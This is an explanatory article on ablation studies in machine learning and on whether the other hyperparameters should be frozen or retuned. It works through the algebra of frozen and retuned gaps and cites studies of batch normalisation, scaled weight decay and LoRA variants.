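# Frozen or retuned hyperparameters in ablation studies of training methods

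## What is an ablation, and what does it hold constant?

In an ablation study, researchers remove one part of a system and measure how much worse the system performs without it. In machine learning, the system is usually a model and the procedure that trained it. Papers usually report the results in a table, with one row for the full method and one for each version that lacks something. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes a simple procedure in which researchers remove a component, retrain the model without it, and compare the results. In its example, a classifier with ten input features reaches 88% precision. If precision falls to 55% after retraining without one of them, that feature was probably important, but if precision doesn't change, the feature probably did little.

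To retrain a model without the component under test, a researcher has to choose values for the many other settings that affect training. The researcher can keep the values that suited the original model or search for new ones, and this choice can change the conclusion about the component.

### Components and hyperparameters

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many steps. At each step, the training program runs a batch of examples through the network, computes a loss (a number that measures how wrong the outputs are), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

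A component is a part of a training method that a researcher can remove and still train the network. For example, the training method for a network that sorts photographs by the animal in them might include random cropping and weight decay. Random cropping means that the network rarely sees exactly the same picture twice. Weight decay pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at every step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training pictures. A component can also be a penalty in the loss, a normalisation step or a whole stage of training.

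A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses before training, unlike a weight, which the network learns. The most important one here is the learning rate, a multiplier that controls how far each step moves the weights. If it is very small, the network barely improves in the time available, and if it is very large, the steps overshoot and the loss can diverge. Removing weight decay also removes the hyperparameter that sets its strength, but the learning rate still needs a value.

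Researchers can't reliably compute good hyperparameter values in advance, so they run a hyperparameter search, which means training the model many times under different configurations and keeping the configuration that scores best on data held back from training. The search space is the set of hyperparameters they may vary and the range they allow for each. The tuning budget is the number of configurations they try, or the compute used to try them.

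Chance also affects every score. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The same configuration gives different scores under different seeds, so a half-point difference between two rows of an ablation table may be due to chance.

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for the results. The agent chooses each action using a rule called its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. Developers also train language models this way, with the model as the policy, its output text as the action and a score for that text as the reward. Because the policy generates its own training data during training, a change to one component or setting also changes the data that later steps learn from.

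### From brain surgery to leave-one-out

*AutoAblation* (Sheikholeslami, Meister and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to a 19th-century surgical procedure in which the experimenter removed part of a mammal's brain and watched for changes in its behaviour. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, is usually credited with bringing the term "ablation" into the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. His motive still applies, since engineers design each part of a system separately and it is often unclear how much any one part contributes to the performance of the whole.

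The kind of ablation closest to surgery removes parts of a network that has already been trained. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy, then disabled its units one at a time. Disabling one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while disabling another lowered it by only 1.4. In a much larger image classifier, they removed groups of filters (small pattern detectors) and then trained the damaged network further. Most of the lost accuracy returned within a single episode of this recovery training, even after they had removed up to 80% of the filters in a layer. The drop immediately after removal measured how heavily the trained network relied on those filters, but it was a poor guide to whether a network could manage without them.

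Ablations of training methods avoid that trap because the researcher retrains from the start, so the weights can adapt to the missing part. But the hyperparameters adapt only if the researcher searches again. Otherwise, they may still suit the method with the part included. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) makes a related complaint, that ablations which alter a network's structure look more like a parameter search than like the biological procedure. This is fair as a description, since every row in such an ablation table is a newly trained model with its own design. It also raises the question of how well the researcher chose the rest of that design.

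Most papers use one of two layouts, according to Krishnamachari's (2026) tutorial for beginning researchers, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*. A leave-one-out ablation removes one component from the full method and reruns the experiment. An add-one-in ablation starts from a baseline, a simpler method used for comparison, and adds the components one at a time. Sheikholeslami and colleagues consider removing one component per trial perhaps the most common form.

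Both layouts compare a full method, which includes the component under test, with a reduced method, which is the same method without it. They can still disagree because the other components present differ. Suppose that cropping and weight decay can each prevent memorisation alone. Removing either one in a leave-one-out ablation then has little effect, because the other still prevents memorisation. In an add-one-in ablation, whichever the researcher adds first produces most of the improvement. Krishnamachari makes the general point that experiments varying one factor at a time cannot detect interactions between factors.

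The term also covers changing a part of a method or swapping it for another. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) collected 230 ablations from 83 machine-learning papers and classed 41% as removals and 59% as modifications of this kind. Both kinds of ablation raise the question of whether to freeze or retune the remaining settings, but only a removal directly tests whether the method needs the part.

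### Two readings of "everything else equal"

An ablation is meant to change one thing and keep everything else equal. On the plainest reading, "equal" means the same values, so the reduced method runs with the full method's learning rate, batch size and other settings. Sheikholeslami and colleagues built their software around something close to this reading. The user writes the training code once, and the program applies the same training logic, on the same data, to each variant of the model. A frozen ablation leaves every remaining hyperparameter at the value used for the full method. It takes little compute, since each component needs only one extra training run per seed.

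"Equal" can also mean that each method is treated the same way. *AWARE, Beyond Sentence Boundaries* (2025), which concerns a classifier for student essays, states a rule of tuning each variant individually with the same resources to keep the comparison fair. The learning rates may then differ between variants, but the search effort stays constant. A retuned ablation is one in which the same search procedure tunes both the full and the reduced method.

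Suppose the photograph classifier scores 90% with weight decay, at its best learning rate of 0.001. Without weight decay, it scores 84% at that same rate and 88% at 0.003, the best rate in a new search. The frozen gap, which is the difference at shared settings, is six percentage points. The retuned gap, which is the difference when each method has its own best settings, is two percentage points.

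In practice, retuning after an ablation can change the selected settings. *Hidden in the Multiplicative Interaction* (2026) proposes a gate that lets a model combining several kinds of data discount an unreliable source. Its appendix notes that removing a part can substantially shift the best learning rate, regularisation and temperature (a setting for how sharply the model separates candidates), so a drop in score may reflect poor tuning. The paper therefore repeated the search for every ablation, with 50 training runs each. The search selected a learning rate of about 0.0009 for the full model and about 0.0033 for the version without one normalisation step. Some of that difference may be noise, because a second search of 50 runs could well select different values. Taken at face value, though, the results mean that an ablation with frozen settings would have trained the reduced model at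 less than a third of its best learning rate.

Removing a component could still lower accuracy sharply after retuning. On an artificial dataset in the same paper, the full model reached 87.3% accuracy, while the model without the gate reached only 32.5% after its own hyperparameter search. Without one optional feature of the gate, accuracy was 89.2%, slightly above the full model.

"The same procedure" also needs some interpretation. *MambaSL* (2026), which studies a model that classifies time series, ran a grid search (trying every combination from a list of values) for each ablated version. Removing one part left only an eighth of the hyperparameter configurations valid, so an identical grid would have given the reduced model far fewer chances to do well. To compensate, the researchers widened the ranges of two other hyperparameters. The reduced model's accuracy improved, though it still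 lagged on some datasets. In *AWARE, Beyond Sentence Boundaries*, which studies an essay classifier, it was the full model that had no joint search of its own. The researchers assembled it from the best pieces of their earlier searches on the smaller variants. If that biased the comparison, it probably worked against the full model.

### Scientific, nuisance and fixed hyperparameters

*Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023), a guide for practitioners hosted by Google, sorts hyperparameters by their role in an experiment in its chapter *A scientific approach to improving model performance*. A scientific hyperparameter is one whose effect the experimenter wants to measure. A nuisance hyperparameter is one the experimenter must optimise over to compare the scientific values fairly. A fixed hyperparameter keeps a single value throughout. The guide counts the choice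 of whether to include a component as a hyperparameter, so in an ablation the component's presence is the scientific hyperparameter. The frozen and retuned designs differ in how they treat the other hyperparameters.

A hyperparameter's role depends on the question. If the question is whether a network with more layers has a lower error, the number of layers is a scientific hyperparameter and the learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter, because the best learning rate generally depends on the architecture. A comparison at one shared rate would mix the effect of the extra layers with the effect of how well that rate suits each network. The chapter therefore recommends tuning the learning rate separately for each number of layers, and it applies the same rule to removing a component. To decide whether weight decay is worth including, the experimenter should compare the best result with weight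 decay against a baseline without it whose learning rate is tuned equally well.

When an experiment fixes a hyperparameter, its conclusion may not hold at other values. A frozen ablation fixes every nuisance hyperparameter, so this caveat applies to each of them. The caveat matters more when the hyperparameter interacts strongly with the component being ablated. Google's chapter advises experimenters to assume that optimiser settings, such as the learning rate, need separate tuning unless they have strong evidence to the contrary.

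Settings with the same name can be different hyperparameters. Adam and Nesterov momentum are two common optimisers, the algorithms that turn the loss into weight changes. Both have a learning rate, but the values that work well typically differ by several orders of magnitude, and the chapter treats them as two separate hyperparameters. If a researcher swaps one optimiser for the other and keeps the learning rate at 0.001, the same number has a different effect on training.

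The guide does, however, advise fixing a nuisance hyperparameter when the resulting caveat is less burdensome than searching over it. Each additional hyperparameter makes the search space larger, and with a limited budget the experimenter may tune all of them badly and reach the wrong conclusion anyway. Frozen settings also suit some questions, such as how an existing system would behave if a part failed. The guide's advice rests more on experience than on controlled evidence. Google's introduction presents it as the opinions of five practitioners and assumes supervised learning (training on labelled examples) or something similar, so we would need separate evidence to know whether it carries over to reinforcement learning.

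### Why the reading matters

Reviewers often ask for ablations. Abramovich and Chechik found that nearly half of the papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, between 2023 and 2025 drew at least one review that mentioned them. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), researchers often run ablations after the fact, to justify a design choice by showing that the new module yields a measurable benefit.

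*Less Is More* (2026) presents MFTune, a tool that tunes the settings of software systems, and compares it with two simplified versions. One omits the opening phase, and the other reduces a two-stage search to a single stage. The complete tool ranked best in five of six cases, and the paper concluded that both parts were "essential to the superiority of MFTune". The comparison supports the claim that those two simplified versions usually did worse. "Essential" is a stronger claim, because it covers every reasonable way of building the tool without one of those parts, including ways that compensate with different settings elsewhere.

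Readers who treat an ablation table as a list of indispensable parts will also use it to judge how simple the method could be. If removing any one of five parts lowers the score, the method seems to need all five, and the next team copies them along with their code and settings. If retuning the learning rate after a removal would have recovered most of the drop, some of that complexity was avoidable. Google's chapter raises a related concern about changes that stay in a training pipeline through "historical accident", because they happened to be present in runs that went well.

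An ablation can therefore test whether a component is necessary only relative to a stated tolerance and a stated tuning procedure. The component is necessary if removing it lowers performance by more than that tolerance under that procedure. In the invented example above, with a tolerance of three points, weight decay is necessary at frozen settings but not after retuning.

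## Why do frozen settings favour the method they were tuned for?

In the photograph classifier above, removing weight decay led to a six-point drop at frozen settings and a two-point drop after retuning. If a researcher tunes the full method and reuses its settings for the reduced method, the drop at frozen settings is always at least as large as the drop after retuning, apart from noise and flaws in the search. A few lines of algebra show why.

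### The shortfall inside the frozen gap

Write f(c, h) for a method's score, averaged over seeds, where higher is better. The first argument, c, is 1 if the component is present and 0 if it is absent. The second, h, stands for all the remaining hyperparameters. Let h₁ be the settings at which the full method scores highest, and h₀ the settings at which the reduced method scores highest. Then:

retuned gap = f(1, h₁) − f(0, h₀)

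frozen gap = f(1, h₁) − f(0, h₁)

Both gaps start from the full method's best score and differ only in what they subtract from it. It follows that:

frozen gap = retuned gap + [f(0, h₀) − f(0, h₁)]

The term in brackets is the reduced method's shortfall, the score it loses by running at the full method's best settings instead of its own. The shortfall can't be negative, because no settings give the reduced method a higher score than h₀ does. Freezing therefore overstates the component's value by this amount.

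Part of the frozen gap is the score the ablated version loses by running at settings tuned for the full method. This loss doesn't depend on the full method's score, so a component that adds nothing can still have a large frozen gap if removing it moves the best settings a long way. Ranking components by their frozen gaps therefore partly reflects how far each removal moves the best learning rate.

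The same inequality makes some frozen results very informative. If removing a component lowers the score by only 0.2 points at settings tuned for the full method, retuning the version without it can only shrink the gap, so the researcher can drop the component without a second hyperparameter search.

Researchers don't always tune the full method first, though. For any shared settings h, the same algebra gives:

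gap at h = retuned gap + reduced method's shortfall at h − full method's shortfall at h

Suppose a team spends months tuning a baseline, then adds a component and keeps the same hyperparameters. The baseline is already at its best settings, but the new method would perform better with settings of its own. The comparison therefore understates the component's benefit, and the team may discard something useful.

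If the settings suit neither method, perhaps because the team copied them from another project, both methods perform below their best. The error in the comparison is then the difference between the two shortfalls. It can favour either method, and nobody can tell which without trying other settings.

### An invented example

Suppose that the learning rate is the only remaining hyperparameter, and that each method's score is its peak minus 1.5 times the squared distance from its best learning rate, measured in doublings. The full method peaks at 80 with a rate of 0.004. The reduced method peaks at 79.5 with a rate of 0.001, two doublings lower. The retuned gap is therefore 0.5 points. These are the results at five shared rates:

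| Shared learning rate | Full method | Reduced method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 66.5 | 78.0 | −11.5 |
| 0.001 (best for the reduced method) | 74.0 | 79.5 | −5.5 |
| 0.002 | 78.5 | 78.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.004 (best for the full method) | 80.0 | 73.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.008 | 78.5 | 66.0 | 12.5 |

With the setting frozen at 0.004, the reduced method falls short by 1.5 × 2² = 6 points. Adding this to the retuned gap of 0.5 points gives a frozen gap of 6.5, so the surviving share (the retuned gap divided by the frozen gap) is about 8%. At 0.001, the same component seems to reduce performance by 5.5 points. At 0.002, both methods fall short by 1.5 points, so the shortfalls happen to cancel and the comparison gives the correct gap.

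The error depends heavily on how far apart the two best rates are. If they were one doubling apart instead of two, the shortfall would be 1.5 points, the frozen gap 2 points, and the surviving share 25%.

The algebra holds for a score curve of any shape, but the numbers in the table depend on the score falling with the squared distance from the optimum. Some evidence suggests this shape is reasonable close to the optimum. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, trained 1,024 random configurations of each of three models: a small language model, a text classifier and an image classifier. Near the best configuration, a quadratic curve plus normally distributed noise fitted the results well, and this region covered between a third and a half of the search space. They also found that fewer hyperparameters effectively matter than a researcher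 can vary. Removing a component can therefore shift the best values of some hyperparameters while the frozen values still score almost as well.

Further from the optimum, the score can collapse. Suppose the reduced method in the example diverges at any rate above 0.003. At 0.004 it ends up guessing, and scores 10 if there are ten equally common classes. The frozen gap is now 70 points and the surviving share is below 1%, although the reduced method still reaches 79.5 at its own best rate. An entry of "failed to train" in an ablation table means that the method fails at those settings. The researcher has to try lower rates to find out whether it fails everywhere.

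### When a component's strength can be zero

For many components, the retuned gap also has a lower limit. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument for optimisers. Plain gradient descent changes the weights by the learning rate times the gradient, which is the slope of the loss at the current weights. Momentum does the same and adds a fraction of the previous step. With that fraction at zero, momentum is identical to gradient descent, so perfectly tuned momentum can't do worse than perfectly tuned gradient descent.

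The argument also applies to any component whose strength can be set to zero, such as weight decay or a penalty in the loss. Tuning the full method includes searching over that strength, and a strength of zero gives the reduced method. With perfect tuning, the retuned gap lies between zero and the frozen gap.

If setting a hyperparameter to zero switches a component off, then the component can't do harm once perfectly tuned, so finding that it "does no harm" is uninformative. The useful findings are how much it helps and how much extra tuning it needs. Choi and colleagues similarly argue that an optimiser with more hyperparameters may need more tuning, so there should be a theoretical or experimental reason for using it. Some components have no zero setting. Batch normalisation, for example, is normally either in the network or not, and a network could in principle do better without it however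 carefully both versions were tuned.

Real searches are finite, and this breaks the guarantee. Some searches leave the strength at a default. Momentum with its fraction fixed at 0.9, for example, no longer includes gradient descent as a special case, and Choi and colleagues treat it as a different optimiser from momentum with a free fraction. In other cases the equivalent setting exists but is hard to reach. Adam has a small constant, epsilon, that prevents division by zero and is usually set to 0.00000001. Adam can imitate momentum closely only if epsilon becomes very large and the learning rate grows with it. Few researchers would think to look there, and the rankings of optimisers changed when Choi and colleagues widened the search in their experiments.

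The additional hyperparameter also makes a good configuration harder to find. Suppose a random learning rate has a one-in-five chance of working well, and a random strength has a one-in-five chance of doing no harm. Ten random trials would then find a good configuration 89% of the time for the reduced method, but only 34% of the time for the full method. The full method could easily lose a comparison that it would win with unlimited trials.

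More trials help less when more hyperparameters matter. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the expected error that remains after random search. Doubling the number of trials cuts this error to a quarter if one hyperparameter effectively matters, but only to a half if two do.

### Why the best learning rate moves

Removing a component changes either the loss or how the optimiser descends it, so the same step size has a different effect. For example, a network with a single weight w might have the loss ½aw². This is a bowl with its lowest point at w = 0, and a measures how sharply it curves. The gradient is aw, so one step at learning rate η changes the weight from w to (1 − ηa)w.

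The weight moves closer to zero only if the learning rate η is below 2/a, where a is the curvature. Above that limit, each step overshoots so far that the weight ends up further from zero than it started, and training diverges. If a component halves the curvature, the largest usable learning rate doubles, and removing the component brings it back down to its original value. Components can also change the best learning rate in other ways. For example, many optimisers multiply the strength of weight decay by the learning rate, so changing the learning rate also changes the amount of decay.

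Batch normalisation, a well-studied component, raises the limit. It works on activations, the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. For each channel (the output of one pattern detector), it subtracts the average over the current batch and divides by the standard deviation. It then applies a learned scale and shift.

*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the technique and explained why it should allow higher learning rates. Doubling all the weights in a layer leaves the normalised output unchanged and halves the gradient for those weights, so a step that makes the weights too large leads to smaller steps afterwards. In a network without batch normalisation, larger weights amplify the gradient, which leads to still larger steps.

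Wei, Stokes and Schwab (2019) reached a compatible result from the shape of the loss in *Mean-field Analysis of Batch Normalization*. They calculated that batch normalisation flattens the loss, as in the bowl with a smaller a, and their experiments supported the maximum learning rates they predicted.

Depth makes the problem worse. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues, 2018) examined a network without normalisation during the step at which it diverged. Activations in the later layers were orders of magnitude larger than those in the early layers. Batch normalisation prevents this build-up by bringing every layer back to the same scale.

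### Batch normalisation at high and low learning rates

Bjorck and colleagues also measured the effect of removing batch normalisation from a 110-layer residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. They trained the network to sort the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. With batch normalisation, it trained at an initial learning rate of 0.1 and finished in 165 epochs, or passes through the training data. Without it, the network diverged at that rate, so an ablation that kept the learning rate frozen would have produced only a failed run.

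They then lowered the learning rate to 0.0001, a thousandth of the original, and the network without batch normalisation did train. It needed roughly 2,400 epochs, over fourteen times as many as the normalised network had needed at 0.1, and was still less accurate. Batch normalisation therefore kept an advantage in both speed and accuracy after retuning.

At a learning rate of 0.0001, the network with batch normalisation did no better than the network without it. Batch normalisation would therefore have looked useless in a comparison run only at 0.0001 and indispensable in one run only at 0.1. Bjorck and colleagues concluded that most of its benefit comes from the higher learning rates it allows.

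They also removed parts of batch normalisation. Removing the learned scale and shift lowered accuracy by only about 0.6% and left the best learning rate at 0.1, so freezing the rate would have done no harm. When they then removed the subtraction of the average, the best rate fell to 0.01. When they removed the division by the standard deviation instead, it fell to 0.003. An ablation frozen at 0.1 would have tested the scale and shift fairly, but not the other two parts. In these runs, the best rate was consistently the highest one that didn't diverge. If the best rate is at that limit, any removal that lowers the limit will make the reduced method diverge at the frozen rate.

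An appendix to the paper reports a component swap that follows the same pattern as the invented example. Group normalisation and layer normalisation are alternatives to batch normalisation that average over different sets of activations. At a shared rate of 0.1, group normalisation reached 93.1% and layer normalisation 85.4%, a gap of 7.7 percentage points. Layer normalisation did best at 0.01, reaching 91.7%, and with each method at its own best rate the gap was only 1.4 points. At a shared rate of 0.01, layer normalisation was half a point ahead. The comparison tested only four rates, none between 0.01 and 0.1, so a finer search might have changed the gap.

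Later work disputed that higher learning rates are the main benefit of batch normalisation. In *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, De and Smith (2020) trained a 16-layer residual network with and without batch normalisation, tuning the learning rate separately at each batch size. With small batches, the best rates for the two versions were similar and far below the point of divergence, because gradient noise limits the useful step size long before instability does. The normalised network was still more accurate. Removing batch normalisation therefore barely changes the best learning rate when batches are small, so a frozen ablation should give roughly the right answer. The normalised network benefited from higher rates only with large batches.

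De and Smith argued that the main benefit of batch normalisation is that it makes deeper networks trainable. At the start of training, the variance of the activations in a residual network without normalisation doubles with every block. With normalisation, it grows only in proportion to the number of blocks, so each block in a deep network changes the signal only slightly. Their results fit this explanation. At 16 layers, after separate tuning, the network reached 93.5% accuracy with batch normalisation and 93.0% without it. At 100 layers, it reached 94.7% with batch normalisation and failed without it at every learning rate they tried, from about 0.001 to 4. The earlier success at 0.0001 is consistent with this failure, because that rate is ten times lower than any they tried and they trained for only 200 epochs.

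Retuning the learning rate over that range therefore did not rescue the deeper network, but changing another setting did. The version without normalisation had a learnable multiplier, initially set to one, on the output of each block's layers. When De and Smith started the multiplier at zero, so that every block initially passed its input through unchanged, the 100-layer network reached 94.2%. With a tolerance of one point, batch normalisation is necessary in this experiment if the search covers only the learning rate, but not if it also covers the multiplier's starting value. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) lists further work of this kind, including high-performing image networks that combine careful initialisation with limits on the size of the gradients.

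The gap between two methods after retuning also depends on the settings that stay fixed during the search. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, De and Smith compared batch normalisation with a version of their multiplier method and tuned the learning rate for each. With 256 images per batch, batch normalisation scored 75.0% and the multiplier method 74.9%. With 4,096, they scored 74.9% and 70.8%. De and Smith ran each learning rate only once, so the 0.1-point gap means little, but the 4.1-point gap is harder to attribute to chance.

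A shared learning rate is sometimes harmless. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes small language models that gradually lost their internal normalisation during training. They used the same schedule as the ordinary models, with a peak learning rate of 0.0003. As long as the final normalisation layer stayed in place, the training curves were very similar except near the end. If 0.0003 was a good rate for the ordinary models, this is strong evidence that gradually removing normalisation did little harm, because retuning could only have helped the models that lost it. However, normalisation was fully active while the learning rate was rising at the start, and Bjorck and colleagues found that divergence typically happens within the first few batches, so we can't infer that these models would have trained without normalisation from the beginning.

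Poor settings may hurt larger models less. In 2026 experiments on language models, Lourie and colleagues measured the share of random configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character (a measure of how well a model predicts text) of the best one. The share rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million weights to 28.1% for models with 134 million. If reduced methods follow the same trend, their shortfall at frozen settings should shrink as models grow.

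How much easier tuning becomes with model size depends on the design. Lourie and colleagues compared placing the normalisation layers before each block's computation with placing them after the block adds its result to its input. Larger models were much easier to tune with the layers placed before, but only slightly easier with them placed after, where many configurations still clustered around a poor score. A researcher who switched to the second design and kept the old settings would still run a considerable risk of underrating it.

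## How much of a component's measured benefit survives retuning?

The algebra doesn't determine how large the reduced method's shortfall is in practice. In an early case from language-model research, tuning accounted for the whole benefit. The case involved the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it. As Lee, Ko and colleagues recount in *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), Melis and colleagues re-examined two published improvements on the LSTM that their inventors had attributed to more complex designs. They found that the gains came from more careful hyperparameter tuning, and that the standard LSTM performed best after fair tuning. The changes in optimiser rankings that Choi and colleagues found are a related case.

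Neither result shows how much of a single component's benefit survives retuning. Several more recent studies report this share or give enough detail to calculate it, and it ranges from almost none of the benefit to probably most of it.

### Scaled weight decay at a poor shared setting

Muon is an optimiser for the weight matrices in a network's hidden layers, and developers now train large language models with it. They usually combine it with weight decay. If ηₜ is the learning rate at step t and λ is the strength of the decay, ordinary decay multiplies the weights at each step by:

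1 − ηₜλ

The learning rate climbs to a peak early in training and then falls, so the decay already weakens towards the end. Scaled weight decay makes it weaken faster. It multiplies the strength by the current learning rate as a fraction of the peak, so each step multiplies the weights by:

1 − ηₜλ × (ηₜ / peak learning rate)

Scaled decay and ordinary decay are identical at the peak learning rate. Once the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak, scaled decay shrinks the weights only a tenth as much as ordinary decay.

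*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) compared the two methods on small language models that use only some of their weights for each token (a word or piece of a word). The smallest used 1.9 million weights per token. Models were scored in bits per byte, which is similar to the bits per character above, and lower is better. Xin first ran both methods at the same settings, taken from a formula Microsoft AI had fitted for its MAI-Base-2 model. Scaled decay scored 0.0350 bits per byte lower, while the variation between random seeds was about 0.0010. The improvement equaled the gain from a 1.52-fold increase in compute.

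Xin then tuned each method separately, varying the learning rate and the product of learning rate and decay strength. If the learning rate doubles, the decay strength has to halve to shrink the weights by the same amount, so a search that changes only one of them soon leaves the region of good settings. For each method, Xin tried three learning rates and a range of products, each double the last, and fitted a quadratic surface to the scores. Xin extended the grid whenever the best point fell on its edge. Xin then trained again with each method at its best settings, using four seeds per method.

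The gap fell to 0.0026 bits per byte, 7.4% of the original, and the compute saving fell from 1.52-fold to 1.03-fold. Scaled decay still did better on all four seeds, so the remaining advantage is probably real. But it may be too small to matter much, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0018 to 0.0034, and before the experiment Xin had set 0.002 as the smallest difference of practical importance.

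Most of the original gap arose because the shared product was too large for both methods, at 5.4 times the best value for ordinary decay and 3.8 times the best value for scaled decay. Scaled decay applies about 73% as much total decay over a run as ordinary decay, so the excess harmed its results less.

The 7.4% also doesn't measure how misleading an ordinary frozen ablation would have been, because the shared settings suited neither method. In an ordinary frozen ablation, the researcher would tune scaled decay and then remove the scaling. The two best products differ by a factor of only 1.4, so ordinary decay would lose much less. Xin's sweep of the product alone, which gave a retuned gap of 0.0036, allows a rough estimate. If both score curves are quadratics of the same shape, ordinary decay loses roughly another 0.0036 at scaled decay's best product. The frozen gap would then be about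 0.007, and about half of it would survive retuning.

A formula based on total decay did not reliably replace a new search for the settings. If total decay were all that mattered, scaled decay's best product should be 1.36 times that of ordinary decay. Xin measured 1.41, but the confidence interval ran from 0.88 to 2.25, which included 1, or no difference. Under another schedule, which holds the learning rate at its peak for a long stretch, the same reasoning predicted a ratio of 1.05, but Xin measured 0.29 and has no explanation for it. In that case the formula would have moved the setting in the wrong direction.

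### Does the surviving share grow with model size?

Xin repeated the comparison on models that use 3.9 million and 15 million weights per token, this time sweeping only the product. On that sweep, the share of the benefit that survived retuning rose from 10% at the smallest size to 13% at 3.9 million and 21% at 15 million.

The share rose for two reasons. The retuned gap grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte, which suggests that scaled decay helps larger models slightly more. The gap at the shared settings also shrank, from 0.0350 to 0.0241, because the formula's product was closer to the best value for the larger models. If only the retuned gap had changed, the share would have risen to about 15%. Two studies of the same component could therefore report very different shares just because they started from different settings.

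The evidence that the retuned gap grows with model size is thin. The two larger sizes had one seed per setting. At the smallest size, the gap had a standard deviation of about 0.0007 between seeds, so a rise of 0.0015 is only suggestive. The best product also fell outside the tested range for scaled decay at the middle size and for both methods at the largest, so a wider sweep could change the result. All these models are tiny by current standards, and Xin did not run a planned fourth size of 51 million weights per token. The results don't support extrapolating the trend to deployed models.

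### Variants that mainly move the best learning rate

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a particular task. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes this cheaper by leaving the original weights alone and learning a small correction to them. If a layer has a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, LoRA replaces it with:

W + BA

B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, where r, called the rank, is small. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. B starts at zero, so the correction has no effect until training begins.

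Researchers have proposed many variants of LoRA, often with a different starting point for A and B. PiSSA, for example, splits W into ranked pieces and starts A and B from the largest ones. It then subtracts the product of A and B from the frozen part, so the layer's initial output is unchanged. LoRA-GA chooses its starting point from the gradient of the loss. Each of these variants replaces one part of LoRA with another, and plain LoRA is the reduced method in the comparison.

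Lee and colleagues checked how 64 papers on LoRA variants had chosen their settings. Of these, 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate, and only one considered the learning rate, batch size and rank together. Lee and colleagues then tuned nine variants and plain LoRA themselves. One set of results, for a model called Gemma-3-1B fine-tuned on mathematics, closely resembles the invented example in the previous section. Each score is the average accuracy over three runs:

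| Shared learning rate | PiSSA | Plain LoRA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 13.67 | 9.12 | 4.55 |
| 0.0002 (best for PiSSA) | 20.68 | 17.54 | 3.14 |
| 0.00063 (best for plain LoRA) | 19.11 | 20.46 | −1.35 |
| 0.0011 | 15.53 | 19.83 | −4.30 |

A researcher who tuned the learning rate for PiSSA and then ran plain LoRA at that rate would report a gain of 3.14 points from PiSSA. One who tuned plain LoRA first and kept its rate for PiSSA would conclude that PiSSA does harm. With each method at its own best rate, PiSSA gains 0.22 points, so 7% of the 3.14-point benefit survives retuning. Even this gain could easily be chance, because the standard deviation between runs was almost 0.8 points for both methods.

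Results were similar on other models. On the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, all ten methods came within 0.84 points of one another, each at its best learning rate. Lee and colleagues also tested four of the variants on larger models, with up to 13 billion weights, and the spread between them stayed below two points on both mathematics and programming.

The more sharply the loss curves, the lower the usable learning rate, and this explains much of the difference in best rates. At the start of training on Qwen3-0.6B, the loss curved about ten times as sharply for PiSSA as for plain LoRA, and PiSSA's best rate was ten times lower. The two ratios matched less closely for LoRA-GA, whose loss curved up to 100 times as sharply as plain LoRA's but whose best rate was only 18 times lower.

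Which hyperparameter the researcher retunes also matters. When Lee and colleagues kept PiSSA's learning rate at 0.00002 and tuned only the batch size, it reached at most 16.1%. When they fixed the batch size at any of three values and tuned the learning rate, it reached about 20.6%. A paper could therefore truthfully report a hyperparameter search for every method and still leave most of the shortfall.

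He, Ye and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap at a shared learning rate in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight Llama-3.1 model on mathematics and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. At a rate of 0.000001, LoRA-GA scored 64.06% and plain LoRA 52.82%. Plain LoRA learns slowly at such a low rate because the gradient for A is proportional to B, which starts at zero, so A barely changes until B has grown.

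LoRA-GA's 11.24-point lead over plain LoRA on GSM8K disappeared at higher learning rates. Plain LoRA reached 75.51% at a learning rate of 0.0001, and the best variant, LoRA+, reached 75.59%. LoRA-GA's best score can't be higher than that, so at most 0.08 points of its lead survived, or one of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. He and colleagues tried eight learning rates with only one seed and a rank of 8, but more seeds are unlikely to restore an 11-point lead.

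Some variants may still have a small advantage. In Lee and colleagues' tuned results on mathematics, PiSSA trailed plain LoRA by up to 1.67 points at ranks of 32 and below, and led by 0.33 points at rank 256. DoRA, which learns the size and direction of the weights separately, led plain LoRA by 1.1 points at rank 8. Lee and colleagues also point to LoRA-One, which they did not test. Its inventors reported a gain of about two points after a thorough learning-rate search. Lee and colleagues kept other settings fixed, including the learning-rate schedule, and tuning those could change such small differences.

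A variant can also be useful because it tolerates poor settings, though it may tolerate one and not another. In He and colleagues' experiments, plain LoRA fell from 72.71% to 65.28% when they raised the batch size to 256, while LoRA-GA held up well. But LoRA-GA fell from 72.02% to 51.33% when they added dropout, which randomly blanks some inputs during training, while most other variants hardly changed.

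### A gain that held at every learning rate

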